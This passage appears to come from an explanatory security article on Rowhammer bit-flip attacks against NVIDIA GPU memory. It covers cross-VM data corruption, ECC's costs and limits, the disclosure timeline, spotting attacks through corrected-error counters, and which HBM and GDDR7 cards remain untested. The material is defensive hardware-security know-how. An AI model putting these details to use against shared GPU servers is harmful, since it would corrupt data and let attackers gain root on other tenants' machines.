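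A simpler cross-VM attack would only damage data. If two guests' shares of card memory are adjacent, one guest could access rows on its side of the boundary and flip bits on the other side. The card's limits would not stop this because the attacker would use only permitted addresses. In the GPUThor tests, most kinds of data pattern produced flips up to 15 rows away by the card's row numbering, so one empty row between guests might not be enough. The attack would affect only data near a boundary, and the attacker couldn't choose that data.

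### NVIDIA's response

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. This was good advice at the time, since ECC could correct all the bit flips researchers had found. But on cards with GDDR6, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory (3 GB on a 48 GB card) and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach paper reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

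The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on November 11, 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. The paper does not mention a driver fix. The GPUThor researchers later used the GPUBreach method to gain root with the IOMMU on, so the driver they used must still have had the fault, though they don't give its version. Operators should ask NVIDIA which release, if any, fixes the fault.

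NVIDIA issued a new security notice about GPUThor in August 2026. OSG (2026), a group that supports shared computing for scientific research, told its members that NVIDIA had not assigned a CVE. A scanner that looks for known CVEs would therefore not find the problem. OSG also said that updating the driver would not be enough and advised members to turn on both ECC and an IOMMU that enforces its limits.

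Using ECC is still sound advice, even though GPUThor defeated ECC. With ECC on, an attack on an A6000 needs days of preparation instead of about a minute, and most multi-bit flips crash the GPU instead of going unnoticed. However, GPUThor caused about one crash per hour, and if each took 0.3 hours to repair, the server would be unavailable about 23% of the time.

With ECC, administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may indicate an attack. The A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so administrators need to check it regularly. With passthrough, the guest's driver normally reads the counter, so the provider may not see the rise until the customer has left.

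Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory chips that count how often each row is used. Both would require new hardware. NVIDIA could update its drivers to check messages from the card and separate page tables from data, but these changes would not stop the flips from damaging other data.

### Which data-centre memory is still untested?

NVIDIA's 2025 advice covered many cards besides the A6000, including the A100, H100 and B200, according to ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps*. A card can be on that list without anyone having flipped bits on it. Those three cards use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the GPU, instead of GDDR6.

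GPUThor found no bit flips on several other cards, including the L4, L40 and A10 server cards and the A30, which has HBM2. The A10 has the same GPU chip as the A6000, so the GPU chip alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The memory chips may have a different defence. The search covered only 1 GB on each card and used methods developed for the A6000's generation, so the results do not prove that the cards are safe.

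They reported no tests of HBM3, HBM3e or GDDR7. These newer memories correct errors inside the chips, which hides single bit flips from an attacker and makes weak bits harder to find. Researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the main memory of recent computers. The risk from Rowhammer is therefore unknown for the H100 and newer cards that run most large AI models.
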